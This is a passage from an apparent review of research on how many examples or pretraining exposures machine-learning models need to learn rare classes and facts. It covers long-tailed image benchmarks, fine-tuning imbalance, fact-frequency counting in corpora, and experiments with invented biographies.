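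In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested the output layer separately from the features it uses. They trained a network on Places-LT, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980 images each, and then compared several output layers on the same features. The test set had equal numbers of images per class. On classes with fewer than 20 training images, the original output layer was right 8.2% of the time. Choosing the class with the nearest average image raised this to 27.3%, with no further training. Shortening the weight vectors of common classes, which tend to be longer, raised it to 31.8%. On classes with more than 100 images, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 40.4% with the first method and 37.8% with the second. The features could already distinguish many of the rare scenes that the original output layer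 missed, as the prior-odds argument would suggest.

Regularisation, such as weight decay, can also create a minimum number of examples for a rare class. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) shows mathematically that minority collapse occurs in a simplified network when a rare class has fewer than (λN)² examples, where N is the total number of training examples and λ is the regularisation strength. For N = 10,000 and λ = 0.001, the minimum is 100 examples per rare class. Halving λ, which is not specific to the rare class, reduces the minimum to 25. The paper's experiments matched the predicted threshold. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) proves that at any finite imbalance, sufficiently weak regularisation prevents the collapse.

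### A threshold stated in advance

Tänzer and colleagues found the number 25 by looking at their results. A theory that predicts where a jump will occur is easier to refute, because nobody can search noisy scores afterwards for the largest change. One such theory, the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, predicts that a learner who has met N different items will generalise a rule only if at most N / ln N of them are exceptions. The limit is about 22 exceptions (22%) for N = 100 and about 1,086 (11%) for N = 10,000.

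*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed for the amount of text a child might hear. An earlier study of 14-month-olds, which Shi co-authored, had supported the principle. The predicted limit was 5.77 exceptions in 16 sentences, and the infants learned a word-order rule when 5 of the 16 were exceptions but not when 6 were.

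In Friedman and colleagues' first experiment, each sentence had three invented words followed by the same words in a different order. The rule was ABC-BAC, and exceptions followed ABC-ACB. They trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of training size, proportion of exceptions and number of passes over the data. They then tested each model on 1,000 pairs of sentences made of new words and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to ABC-BAC than to ABC-CAB, an order that never occurred in training. Guessing would give 50%.

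When the training data contained no exceptions, models that made four passes over it learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer. With ten passes, they learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but something from 2,000. For the cases where models did learn, Friedman and colleagues fitted one straight line to the accuracies below the predicted limit on exceptions and another to those above it. None of the six gaps between the lines was statistically significant, and many models still scored well with more exceptions than the principle allows.

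Training only one model per combination might miss a small drop, but the principle predicts a large one, from full learning to complete failure. A more serious weakness is that this test compares the rule with an order the model has never seen instead of with the exceptions, so a model that had learned both patterns equally well could still favor the rule.

The second experiment avoids this problem. The models trained on strings of 16 binary digits, and a string followed the rule if it began with 1. The test compared each such string with one that was identical except that it began with 0. Friedman and colleagues averaged the results of three models for each combination of settings. When the training data contained no exceptions to the rule, accuracy exceeded chance with 400 or more strings after four passes through the data, and with 200 or more after ten. As the proportion of exceptions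 grew, accuracy declined gradually, again with no significant drop at the limit.

This is good evidence against a sharp limit on exceptions in BabyBERTa, but it does not test whether a class needs a minimum number of examples. The effect of repetition is more relevant to that question. In the word-order experiment, models learned substantially from 4,000 sentences with ten passes but not with four. The ten-pass models scored about as well as models trained on 10,000 sentences for four passes, and both processed 40,000 sentences in total. Any reported minimum training count should therefore include the number of passes.

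### Long-tailed images and pretrained models

ImageNet-LT, a standard image-classification dataset, comes close to a controlled experiment. Its makers removed images from a balanced dataset until the 1,000 classes had between 5 and 1,280 training images each, and kept the test set balanced. The rare classes are hardly more difficult than the others. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* that before any training on ImageNet-LT, CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, was 67.9% accurate on the group of classes with the most images, 66.3% on the middle group and 66.0% on the group with the fewest. In the hospital data of Frick and colleagues, by contrast, most of the gap between common and rare classes existed before fine-tuning.

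The table shows accuracy after training, as reported in *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025). Both models have the same basic architecture. LiVT was trained only on ImageNet-LT, while LIFT+ fine-tunes a small part of CLIP.

| Model | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiVT, from scratch | 73.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| LIFT+, from CLIP | 79.9% | 76.1% | 71.7% |

The accuracy gap between the groups of classes with the most and fewest examples is 32.6 points without pretraining on other data and 8.2 points with CLIP. Even the model trained from scratch correctly classified 41% of images from classes with fewer than 20 examples, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Models therefore don't always need 20 examples of a class to recognize it, although averages over three broad groups could hide lower minimums or individual classes that score zero.

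CLIP's results are little evidence of how well models learn from few examples if it saw thousands of pictures of the "rare" classes in pretraining. For this reason, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) does not compare CLIP-based methods with models trained from scratch. It describes CLIP's pretraining data as balanced, but Chen and colleagues argue that such data also have a long tail. They estimated how common each class was in pretraining and found that, on Places-LT, models did worst on classes that were rare in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Adjusting for how common each class was in the fine-tuning data largely corrected the imbalance from fine-tuning, but not the imbalance from pretraining.

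Pretraining can also help with classes that a model rarely identifies correctly at first. On iNaturalist, which covers 8,142 species, CLIP's accuracy was about 4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with LIFT+, it was 80.8% on species with fewer than 20 photographs and 73.0% on those with more than 100. The counts in iNaturalist arose naturally, and the rarer species may be easier to tell apart, so the difference does not show that extra photographs lower accuracy.

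### When fine-tuning makes a known class worse

If a model already recognises a class before fine-tuning, its accuracy on that class can start above zero, and a few examples may not improve it. Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that processes images and text, on ten frequent and ten rare classes at a time. They kept the images of the frequent classes the same and gave each rare class 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 images. They used three seeds, which varied both the choice of rare images and the randomness in training, so the averages reflect both.

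Accuracy on the frequent classes soon approached 100%. On the rare classes of the four fine-grained datasets, it fell below its level before fine-tuning, and it fell further when there were fewer rare images. At these counts, adding rare images mainly reduced the loss of accuracy caused by training on the other classes. In a related experiment on six datasets, recall for rare classes declined steadily as the imbalance grew. Recall on birds and aircraft had collapsed by the time the ratio reached about 30 to 1, while recall on food photographs stayed mostly intact beyond 100 to 1. However, the rare food classes still had more images at those ratios. Each frequent bird class had 29 images, so a ratio of 30 to 1 left about one image per rare class, whereas each frequent food class had 750, so a ratio of 100 to 1 left seven.

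Much of the lost ability was still in the model. Ben Baruch and colleagues separated each layer's computation into the part the original model would have performed and the part added by fine-tuning, then switched off the added part. Recall on the rare classes rose from 67.9% to 89.2% for food and from 34.3% to 77.7% for aircraft. They also tried two practical remedies, which were repeating the rare images until each rare class had as many training examples as a frequent one, and using a different prompt in testing than in training, where the prompts described what the classes look like.

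| Dataset | Images per frequent / rare class | Rare recall | With repeated images | With a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 750 / 5 | 65.7% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Birds | 29 / 1 | 40.8% | 57.4% | 46.3% |
| Aircraft | 60 / 2 | 35.5% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Dogs | 100 / 2 | 57.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

Repeating images changes a class's share of the training data without adding new images, so the gains of 3 to 17 points show that share matters separately from the number of distinct images. Prompt changes had drawbacks on some datasets. On birds, for example, recall for frequent classes fell from 91.5% to 84.9%. With the ratio held constant, recall for rare classes also tended to improve when the frequent classes looked less like them, so the number of images a class needs also depends on how closely other classes resemble it.

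*HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) found that repeating examples generally made small language models perform worse when fine-tuned on health data from phones and wearable devices. This finding is based on accuracy and average error, which mostly reflect the common classes, so accuracy on the rare classes may still have improved.

Controlled evidence from text and tables is more limited. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) varied the fraction of rare-class examples kept in tabular datasets and found that scores rose with the number kept. One method's score rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

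Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, stated hypotheses before fine-tuning two small language models to sort one person's emails. The pool of 587 training emails contained 7 offers and 8 spam messages. An earlier plan had set a minimum of 15 examples per class, but on the day Lucca registered it, a simple word-based classifier had already reached an F1 of 0.36 on offers with 8 examples. In the main study, the larger language model recognised spam under both seeds when it trained on all the emails, but under only one seed when it trained on 100 or 400.

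These results are evidence against a strict minimum of 15, but the test set had just two spam messages and one offer. Even if a model finds both spam messages, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from 0.34 to 1. Lucca also added emails to all classes together, so the study does not isolate the effect of the number of spam emails.

### Examples in the prompt

Labelled examples can also go in a language model's prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) varied the number of examples in the prompt and found no minimum number needed before F1 improved on names of rare diseases. F1 approached an estimated ceiling of 0.763 and reached 95% of it with about four examples. These figures come from a saturating exponential, which cannot represent a threshold, so its good fit supports the finding of no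 minimum and matters more than the estimated ceiling. For symptoms, F1 did not rise steadily with the number of examples, and the exponential did not fit.

*Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), a study of texts about substance use, found even smaller effects. Three examples raised F1 by less than 4% over a prompt with none, and five lowered it by 1–2%. The confidence intervals overlapped, so both changes could be due to chance. In both studies the examples were whole passages, which can contain several types of name or none of a given type, so the number of examples in the prompt is not the number of examples of any one class.

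## How often a fact appears in pretraining text and whether the model recalls it

Researchers can choose how many labelled examples to use in fine-tuning, but they rarely control how often a fact appears in pretraining text. To relate recall to frequency, they have to search the training data afterwards, which is possible only when developers have released it, as with BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo. For the leading commercial models, outsiders have no counts and must use a subject's popularity as a stand-in.

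### Counting exposures

Text can state the same fact in many ways, so most studies count the passages that mention both the fact's subject and its object, and assume that enough of those passages state the fact. For the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet, the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet.

The simplest way to count how often a fact appears is to search for its two names as strings. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the documents that contain both. This search doesn't distinguish a French document containing "France" and "Paris" from an English one, so the fact gets one combined count for both languages. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts sentences instead and accepts alternative names. A sentence that contains both names is more likely to state the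 fact than a document that does, but this method misses facts spread over two sentences, where the second uses "he" instead of a name.

Names can also be ambiguous. "Buffalo" may be a city, an animal or a football team. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, using hyperlinks, an entity linker (a program that uses context to match a name to an entry in a knowledge base) and software that works out what expressions such as "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity mentioned it, according to a language model that checked samples. That share fell to 84% when they searched for the exact main name, and to 27% when they ignored capitals and included aliases.

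Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. They read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 30 may therefore mean that about ten documents state the fact. They dropped questions with a count of zero because the linker had probably failed, so their plots leave out facts that the model never saw.

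If every recorded count were three times too high, the curve of recall against count would shift along a logarithmic axis but keep its shape. Errors that vary from fact to fact make the curve less steep. Suppose the model recalls every fact with at least 100 true exposures and no others, and the true count differs from the recorded one by a random factor, typically about three in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10). The share of facts recalled then rises from 10% to 90% over a 19-fold range of recorded counts. A gradual rise in such a plot is therefore weak evidence against a sharp threshold.

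A fact's total count across the whole corpus also doesn't show when the model saw it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counts only the text that OLMo had processed by a given checkpoint, which was possible because OLMo's developers released the order of its training data. The researchers had no such record for GPT-J, an older model, so they used totals for the entire corpus.

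When a model's training data are secret, researchers usually estimate how often a fact appears in them from the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. These page views measure public interest in the subject, but even a famous person can have obscure facts about them. Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy and found that the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer was a better predictor than page views or the number mentioning either one alone. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity, the number of documents mentioning either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

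Document counts from one corpus can at least be used to rank facts by frequency for a model trained on another. Kandpal and colleagues compared counts for the same questions across five collections of English text and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, adding another web collection adds few documents about rare facts.

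### The rise in question-answering accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM and a family of models from the research group EleutherAI on two sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt included four solved examples but no background text. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant pretraining documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 points per tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

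The plots average all questions within each band of counts, so facts with sharp thresholds at different counts could produce the same gradual rise.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues checked how often human annotators of Natural Questions agreed with one another, and agreement was highest for questions with few relevant documents. But the annotators could see the relevant Wikipedia text, so the result suggests that the rare questions are no harder to understand and is little evidence of how hard the answers are to memorise.

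Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing documents from the training data. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did poorly and the difference was small.

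This shows that the documents help the model answer, although the size of the effect is less certain. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so it was slightly worse in general. A comparison on questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the drop came from this general difference. The experiment also reduced each fact's count straight to zero, without testing any counts in between, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rises gradually or only past a threshold.

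### Small models trained only on Wikipedia

Researchers can count exposures more accurately when they train the models themselves on a modest amount of clean text. Christoph and colleagues trained eight models of four designs, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. To test a fact, they turned each possible answer into a sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and checked whether the model gave the correct sentence the highest probability. The models got 26% to 33% of facts right when fewer than 1,024 sentences mentioned both the fact's subject and its object, and 79% to 89% when more did.

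Christoph and colleagues considered a step function, which would give the exact count at which a model learns a fact, and rejected it. Models can infer a fact from related ones, and they can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. They instead modelled the chance of a correct answer after x exposures as a power law:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀/(1 + x)^α)

Here L₀ is the error rate that remains even with unlimited data, x₀ sets the chance of success without any exposure, and α measures how fast the model learns. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88 for all models, with α between 0.084 and 0.120.

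For the model with the highest α, which has a Llama architecture and 360 million parameters, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.34 at 10 exposures, 0.49 at 100, 0.62 at 1,000 and 0.71 at 10,000. But the model was right on 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 exposures, a rate the formula predicts only at about three million exposures. The overall accuracies imply that only about 3% of the facts were this common, so they had little influence on the fit. The model evidently recalls common facts better than the smooth curve predicts, which could be due to a steeper gradual rise, a threshold or easier questions about common facts, among other things. Christoph and colleagues did not fit a step function to the same data for comparison.

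Gottesman and colleagues trained models with 170 million, 600 million and one billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia. They then had the models complete sentences based on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect below that. Christoph and colleagues instead found that larger models did better on rare facts, while accuracy on common ones did not track model size. The tests may explain the difference, because choosing among listed answers can reveal a weak preference for the right one, whereas completing a sentence requires the model to produce it unaided.

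The same researchers tested the one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and grouped facts by how many passages within each interval mentioned both subject and answer. Among facts with 1 to 10 such passages, the model newly learned 8%. Among those with more than 1,000, it forgot 5.2%, answering correctly at the start of an interval but incorrectly at the end.

Both figures have plausible explanations. An interval covers a little under a fifth of one pass through Wikipedia, so a fact with five exposures in one interval may have had others before. Also, a model can forget only what it has learned. If it knows 60% of common facts and 5% of rare ones, and forgets a tenth of what it knows in each group, it forgets 6% of all common facts and 0.5% of all rare ones. Still, the results are evidence against any fixed number of exposures guaranteeing lasting recall.

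The model may also learn more from passages that name both entities in a fact than from passages that refer to either one by a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Among facts with more than 1,000 exposures, those the model recalled had a higher proportion of passages that named both entities than those it didn't recall. The difference was smaller for facts with 10 to 1,000 exposures, and there was none for the rarest facts, because all their passages used explicit names.

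### The frequency of an entity and of its name

A model may recall a fact about a person under one name but not under another. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B correctly answered that he is a DJ, but it answered "actor" when asked about "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases using 14,672 facts and the alternative names that Wikipedia redirects to the main article. Across 13 models, changes in spelling or punctuation made little difference, but aliases and abbreviations often changed whether the answer was right.

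For ten models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often the text mentioned the entity under any name and how often it used the name given in the question. Because the two counts tend to rise together, they calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely one count tracks accuracy after a linear adjustment for the other. They used the logarithms of both counts.

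| Model and name in the question | Entity count, adjusted for name | Name count, adjusted for entity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, main name | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, main name | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

In all four rows, the entity count helps predict recall even after accounting for the name count. This would not happen if the model stored facts separately under each name, so text that uses one name seems to help with questions that use another. For alternative names, the frequency of the name itself also matters.

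All these correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.148 corresponds to about 2% of the remaining variance in accuracy. Part of the reason is that accuracy for each name comes from just two questions, so it is very noisy. The counts also include every mention of the subject, whether or not the answer appears nearby, and the earlier studies found that such counts predict recall less well than counts of the subject and answer appearing together.

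### One cut-off per language

Liu and colleagues tested whether a fact's frequency alone predicts whether a model recalls it, using OLMo-7B and 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of recall was 0.93. The probability of recall can only be estimated for a group of facts, so this correlation leaves out most of the variation between individual facts.

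For each language, Liu and colleagues then chose the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The cut-offs ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic and classified 60% to 84% of facts correctly, which they describe as much better than random guessing. The table compares the cut-offs with a more demanding baseline, a rule that ignores frequency and always predicts the more common outcome in that language. It uses their counts of right and wrong predictions after they removed facts whose names are the same in another language. Removing those facts changed the cut-off for Spanish and Russian.

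| Language | Cut-off (documents) | Facts | Correct with cut-off | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,485 | 1,197 | 988 | 987 |
| English | 108 | 914 | 751 | 747 |
| Chinese | 502 | 1,192 | 889 | 879 |
| Russian | 201 | 1,084 | 761 | 748 |
| French | 19 | 943 | 588 | 570 |
| Spanish | 5 | 933 | 546 | 497 |

In Arabic, the rule predicts failure for all but one fact, because only that fact lies above the cut-off. In English, 98% of facts lie above it. The high percentages therefore mostly reflect how often the model succeeds or fails in each language. Spanish has the lowest accuracy of the six languages but gains the most from the cut-off, about five percentage points.

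The cut-offs are also uncertain. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly chose them from random samples of 90% of the facts, 95% of the English cut-offs fell between 1 and 146, and 95% of the Arabic ones between 953 and 3,485. The accuracy barely changed, which suggests that many cut-offs work about equally well.

Even if a cut-off predicted recall well, that would not prove that recall jumps there. Suppose the chance of recall follows the log-linear formula used earlier, 0.2 + 0.2 log10(n), and the facts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 exposures. The best cut-off is about 32 exposures, where the chance of recall passes 0.5, and it predicts 71% of outcomes correctly, compared with 60% for always predicting success. Average recall is 0.35 below the cut-off and 0.75 above it, even though the formula has no jump.

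Now suppose that recall is exactly 0.35 for every fact below 32 exposures and 0.75 for every fact above. This curve is a step, but its best cut-off and the accuracy at that cut-off are the same as for the gradual curve. The two curves differ in recall close to the cut-off. Between 20 and 50 exposures, recall rises from 0.46 to 0.54 on the gradual curve and from 0.35 to 0.75 on the step.

Counting a fact's appearances in one language also leaves out what a model learns from other languages. OLMo-7B recalled 210 of the facts in Arabic, and 209 of them were below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such successes to transfer from English. They found that the model's representations of the Arabic and English versions of a question were more similar for these facts than for the rare facts it failed to recall. However, the successes cluster in relations such as continent and religion,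 which have few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses.

### Linear representations of a relation

Merullo and colleagues studied the model's internal representations rather than its answers. A language model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as musicians and their instruments, a single linear formula, Ws + b, approximately converts the representation s of any subject (the musician) into that of its object (the instrument). To test whether the model uses this structure, researchers use the formula to edit a subject's representation and check whether the model then names a different object that they chose. The share of successful edits is called causality.

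The study covered about 25 factual relations in three models. Causality correlated strongly with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects occurred together (r = 0.82). Mean causality exceeded 0.9 above these average counts:

| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |

The abstract of the published paper reverses the last two figures. The larger OLMo needed fewer than half as many co-occurrences as the smaller one. The comparison with GPT-J is less reliable because GPT-J's counts come from a different corpus and counting method.

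For the OLMo models, the pattern held at all eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to two trillion tokens. A relation with 2,000 co-occurrences after 41 billion tokens has about 49 times the share of one that reaches 2,000 after two trillion, yet both are likely to have a linear representation. Count therefore seems to matter more than share here, unlike in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, where invented biographies had to exceed a certain share of the training mix. This evidence is indirect because the relations that reach a given count early are not the same ones that reach it late.

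These counts mark where the average passes 0.9. A gradual curve would also pass that level at some point, so the counts, like the multilingual cut-offs, do not show a jump. A limit of 0.8 would have given lower counts. A larger model would also have a lower count if its curve were higher but equally gradual, without any threshold. Each count is also an average over a whole relation, in which a few very common pairs can outweigh many rare ones, so we can't infer from it how many exposures a single fact needs.

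### Rare facts in larger models

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. For questions in the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the pretraining data, they plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extrapolating that line, they found that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match humans or a strong supervised system. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵, which is still about 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

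The line fit the data closely, but the models tested spanned only a 300-fold range of sizes, and the line was extended to models thousands or millions of times larger. The extrapolation also assumed that only model size would change. Kandpal and colleagues recommended retrieving relevant text instead. When they gave the models three paragraphs found by searching Wikipedia, accuracy rose at every document count, and rose most for rare facts.

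Later results suggest that the estimate was too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the preceding part of the article, usually supplied the fact either by continuing the text or by answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

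The models did worse at recall than at encoding. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it without being shown the article, and two of the questions asked for the subject instead of the object. The strongest models failed this test for about a quarter to a third of the facts, or 11% to 12% if they could reason before answering. Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning raised these rates by 20 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

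Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. If so, an extrapolation from model size leaves out one of the most effective remedies, more computation when the model answers. But about a hundred words of context may help a model infer a fact, not only remember it, even though the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed. The facts also come from Wikipedia, and the training data can contain many copies and paraphrases of a page with few visitors. Many of these "rare" facts could have far more than 100 exposures, so the results are not a like-for-like test of the extrapolation.

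Other 2026 studies also find that an entity's popularity still matters. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* measured the accuracy of long texts that models wrote about an entity. *Beyond Questions* ranked entities by their number of statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and drew 200 from each of three popularity groups.

| Study and model | Measure | Popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Recall of encoded facts, no reasoning | 85% | 63% |
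| Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | The same, with reasoning | 96% | 83% |
| *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, GPT-5 | Accuracy of long texts | 74–88% | 50–63% |
| *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 | Recall | 39% | 24% |

GPT-5.4's precision was nearly the same for the most popular group of entities (79%) and the least popular (76%). The model seems to produce fewer facts about obscure entities rather than many more false ones.

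*Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) tested models on rare facts that could be answered completely or partially. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 failed entirely in 2% to 3% of cases, but each gave the complete answer only about half the time. Measured recall of rare facts can therefore be about 50% or about 98%, depending on whether partial answers count.

Fixed sets of questions may also leave out the rarest facts. *LLMpedia* (2026) instead had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles, following links from one article to the next. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 433 were on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Web searches found usable evidence for 311 of these, confirming 57.6% of the claims, contradicting 0.6% and leaving the rest undecided. The model can evidently recall a good deal about subjects that most tests don't cover. But because both the subjects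 and the claims came from the model, the results don't show how much it can't recall.

None of these studies can plot a frontier model's recall against the actual number of times it saw each fact. Merullo and colleagues partly solve this for models with public weights but secret training data by estimating the counts from the model's internal representations. In three examples, the estimates were off by factors of about 1.4 to 2.8. For the fact that Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the method estimated 575 co-occurrences, while the true number was 1,603. The method requires access to the weights, so outside researchers cannot apply it to GPT-5 or Gemini 3.

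## Experiments that insert facts at controlled frequencies

The retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues compared only two counts for each fact, its original count and zero. Researchers who invent the facts can choose any frequency, and most use biographies of fictional people. No other training data mentions these people, and because their details are random, a model cannot infer one detail from another.

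Gu and colleagues gave each invented person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, they used one of five wordings for each detail and shuffled the sentences. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and trained Pythia models from scratch. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as right only if every token matched. Random guessing would get 0.44% right.

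### The jump in recall

In the table, r is the share of training tokens that come from all the biographies combined. The exposures are approximate, and most are derived from the case where r = 0.1 and a run of 32 billion tokens shows the model each of 320,000 biographies about 100 times.

| Model | Biographies | Share r | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
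| 70M | 320,000 | 0.2 | 32 billion | 200 | 0.4% |
| 70M | 320,000 | 0.2 | 512 billion | 3,000 | near zero |
| 70M | 320,000 | 0.3 | 32 billion | 300 | 7.3% |
| 70M | 320,000 | 0.4 | 32 billion | 400 | 40.4% |
| 410M | 1.28 million | 0.2 | 128 billion | 200 | near zero |
| 410M | 1.28 million | 0.3 | 32 billion | 75 | 0.5% |
| 410M | 1.28 million | 0.4 | 32 billion | 100 | 80% |

For the 70M model, accuracy was at most 0.8% at every share from 0.1 to 0.25, then rose to 27.5% at 0.35 and 58.1% at 0.45. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 3 points above the jump and almost zero below it. The rise is steep even on a logarithmic axis. If accuracy can reach 100%, the scores at 0.3 and 0.45 imply an exponent d of about 7 in the S-shaped formula given earlier. The validation loss also jumped.

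The 410M model recalled most biographies after 100 exposures at a share of 0.4 but almost none after 200 exposures at a share of 0.2, so a fixed minimum number of exposures cannot explain these results.

Gu and colleagues also measured how many training steps the 70M model needed to reach 40% accuracy. If accuracy depended only on the number of exposures, halving the share would double the steps. But for shares of 0.3 and above, the steps grew exponentially with the inverse of the share. The fitted formula predicts that a share of 0.25 needs about 21 times as many steps as a share of 0.5, and the actual number was more than twice the prediction. Longer training therefore helps at a share of 0.3, where accuracy eventually rose from 7.3% to at least 40%, but it quickly becomes impractical at lower shares.

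Deleting biographies can increase the number that a model learns. With r fixed at 0.2, each remaining biography appears more often. The table shows the results for the 410M model trained on 32 billion tokens. The published accuracies stay just below the fraction of biographies kept, so they apparently count deleted people as errors. The last column corrects for this.

| Biographies kept | Exposures of each | Accuracy over all 1.28 million | Estimated accuracy on those kept |
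|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 23.5% | 93% |
| 50% | 100 | 37.5% | 74% |
| 56.25% | 89 | 39.8% | 70% |
| 62.5% | 80 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 100% | 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Accuracy on the remaining biographies rises from about 2% at 80 exposures to about 70% at 89. The whole group's share is the same in every row, so the rise must come from how often each biography appears. These figures agree with the earlier runs of the same length, in which the 410M model failed at 75 exposures and succeeded at 100. However, each row seems to be a single run, so the jump could occur at a different number of exposures with another seed.

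Real biographies gave a similar result. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, had a language model paraphrase each one ten times, and continued training a 410M Pythia model on a mix that contained them. They then added compact entries listing only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the biographical data at 10% of the mix. This made each fact appear about three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many birth dates. Some of this gain may have come from the compact entries being easier to learn from than paragraphs.

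The jump also appeared when the inserted text taught models to calculate the slope of a line or find the largest of 30 numbers, so it is not limited to memorised facts. On the largest-number task, a 70M model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, at a share of 0.5.

### Why limited capacity could cause a jump

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by treating a trained model as a store of limited size that holds whatever reduces the total loss most. Suppose the model can hold M bits of information about its training data, and each of many equally common facts comes up in a fraction p of the predictions it has to make. Each missing bit of information about a fact adds one bit to the loss whenever that fact comes up, or p bits on average. The lowest possible loss on a dataset of such facts is therefore

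F₁(M) = C₁ + p · max(H − M, 0)

where H is the total information in the facts and C₁ is the loss that remains once the model knows them all. Each extra bit of capacity lowers the loss by p until the model has stored everything. The amount of knowledge grows linearly with the size of the model, without a jump.

Web text is different because some of its patterns are far more useful than others. Its loss roughly follows a power law in model size:

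F₂(M) = C₂ + A · M^(−α)

The gain from one more bit is the slope of this curve, αA · M^(−α−1). It shrinks as the model grows because a larger model has already learned common grammar and vocabulary and has only rarer patterns left to learn.

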